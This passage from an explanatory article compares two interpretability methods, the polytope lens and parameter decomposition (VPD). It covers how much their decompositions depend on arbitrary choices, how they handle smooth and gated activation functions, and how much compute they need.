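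Rescaling or reordering the neurons doesn't change the regions, but the groups depend on how the researcher clusters them. In parameter decomposition, the parts must add up to the original weights, which prevents some of the endless splitting seen in learned dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix into a toy network, the stochastic method used only two of the 20 subcomponents. But the matrix doesn't determine the directions of those two, because subcomponents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the identity, and so do subcomponents along those directions turned by 45 degrees.

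In the language model, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers increased the number available eightfold, while the number of transcoder items in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The stable subcomponent count is good evidence against one kind of arbitrary splitting, though two runs could still find different subcomponents and end up with the same count.

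The polytope lens is harder to apply to networks with smooth activation functions. With Swish, a neuron whose sum is 1 outputs 0.73 and can be treated as 73 percent on. Black and colleagues point to an extension of the theory that uses such partial codes, but the regions then have no sharp boundaries. For GPT-2, which uses GELU, they classified each neuron as on or off. Gated neurons are harder still, because even with ReLU in place of Swish, a gated neuron that is on outputs x_gate · x_in. Both factors depend on the input, so their product is not linear, and knowing which neurons are on no longer gives a linear map.

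Parameter decomposition does not need linear regions, so it can in principle handle gated neurons. It would split the gate weights and the linear input weights separately, and researchers would then have to work out which parts act together. The 67-million-parameter model has ungated GELU neurons, so its decomposition doesn't test whether the method works on gated ones. Even for ordinary networks, the stochastic method left researchers to group subcomponents themselves. VPD includes a grouping procedure, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it because most subcomponents made sense individually.

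The polytope lens takes little compute to start using on a large ReLU model, because finding the code for one input requires only a single run of the network. Parameter decomposition needs many runs with altered weights during training, including runs to search for damaging combinations. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers judged the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since proposed a version based on activation space that aims to make decomposition scalable. Other researchers have already traced circuits of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 120 times as large as the model VPD decomposed.
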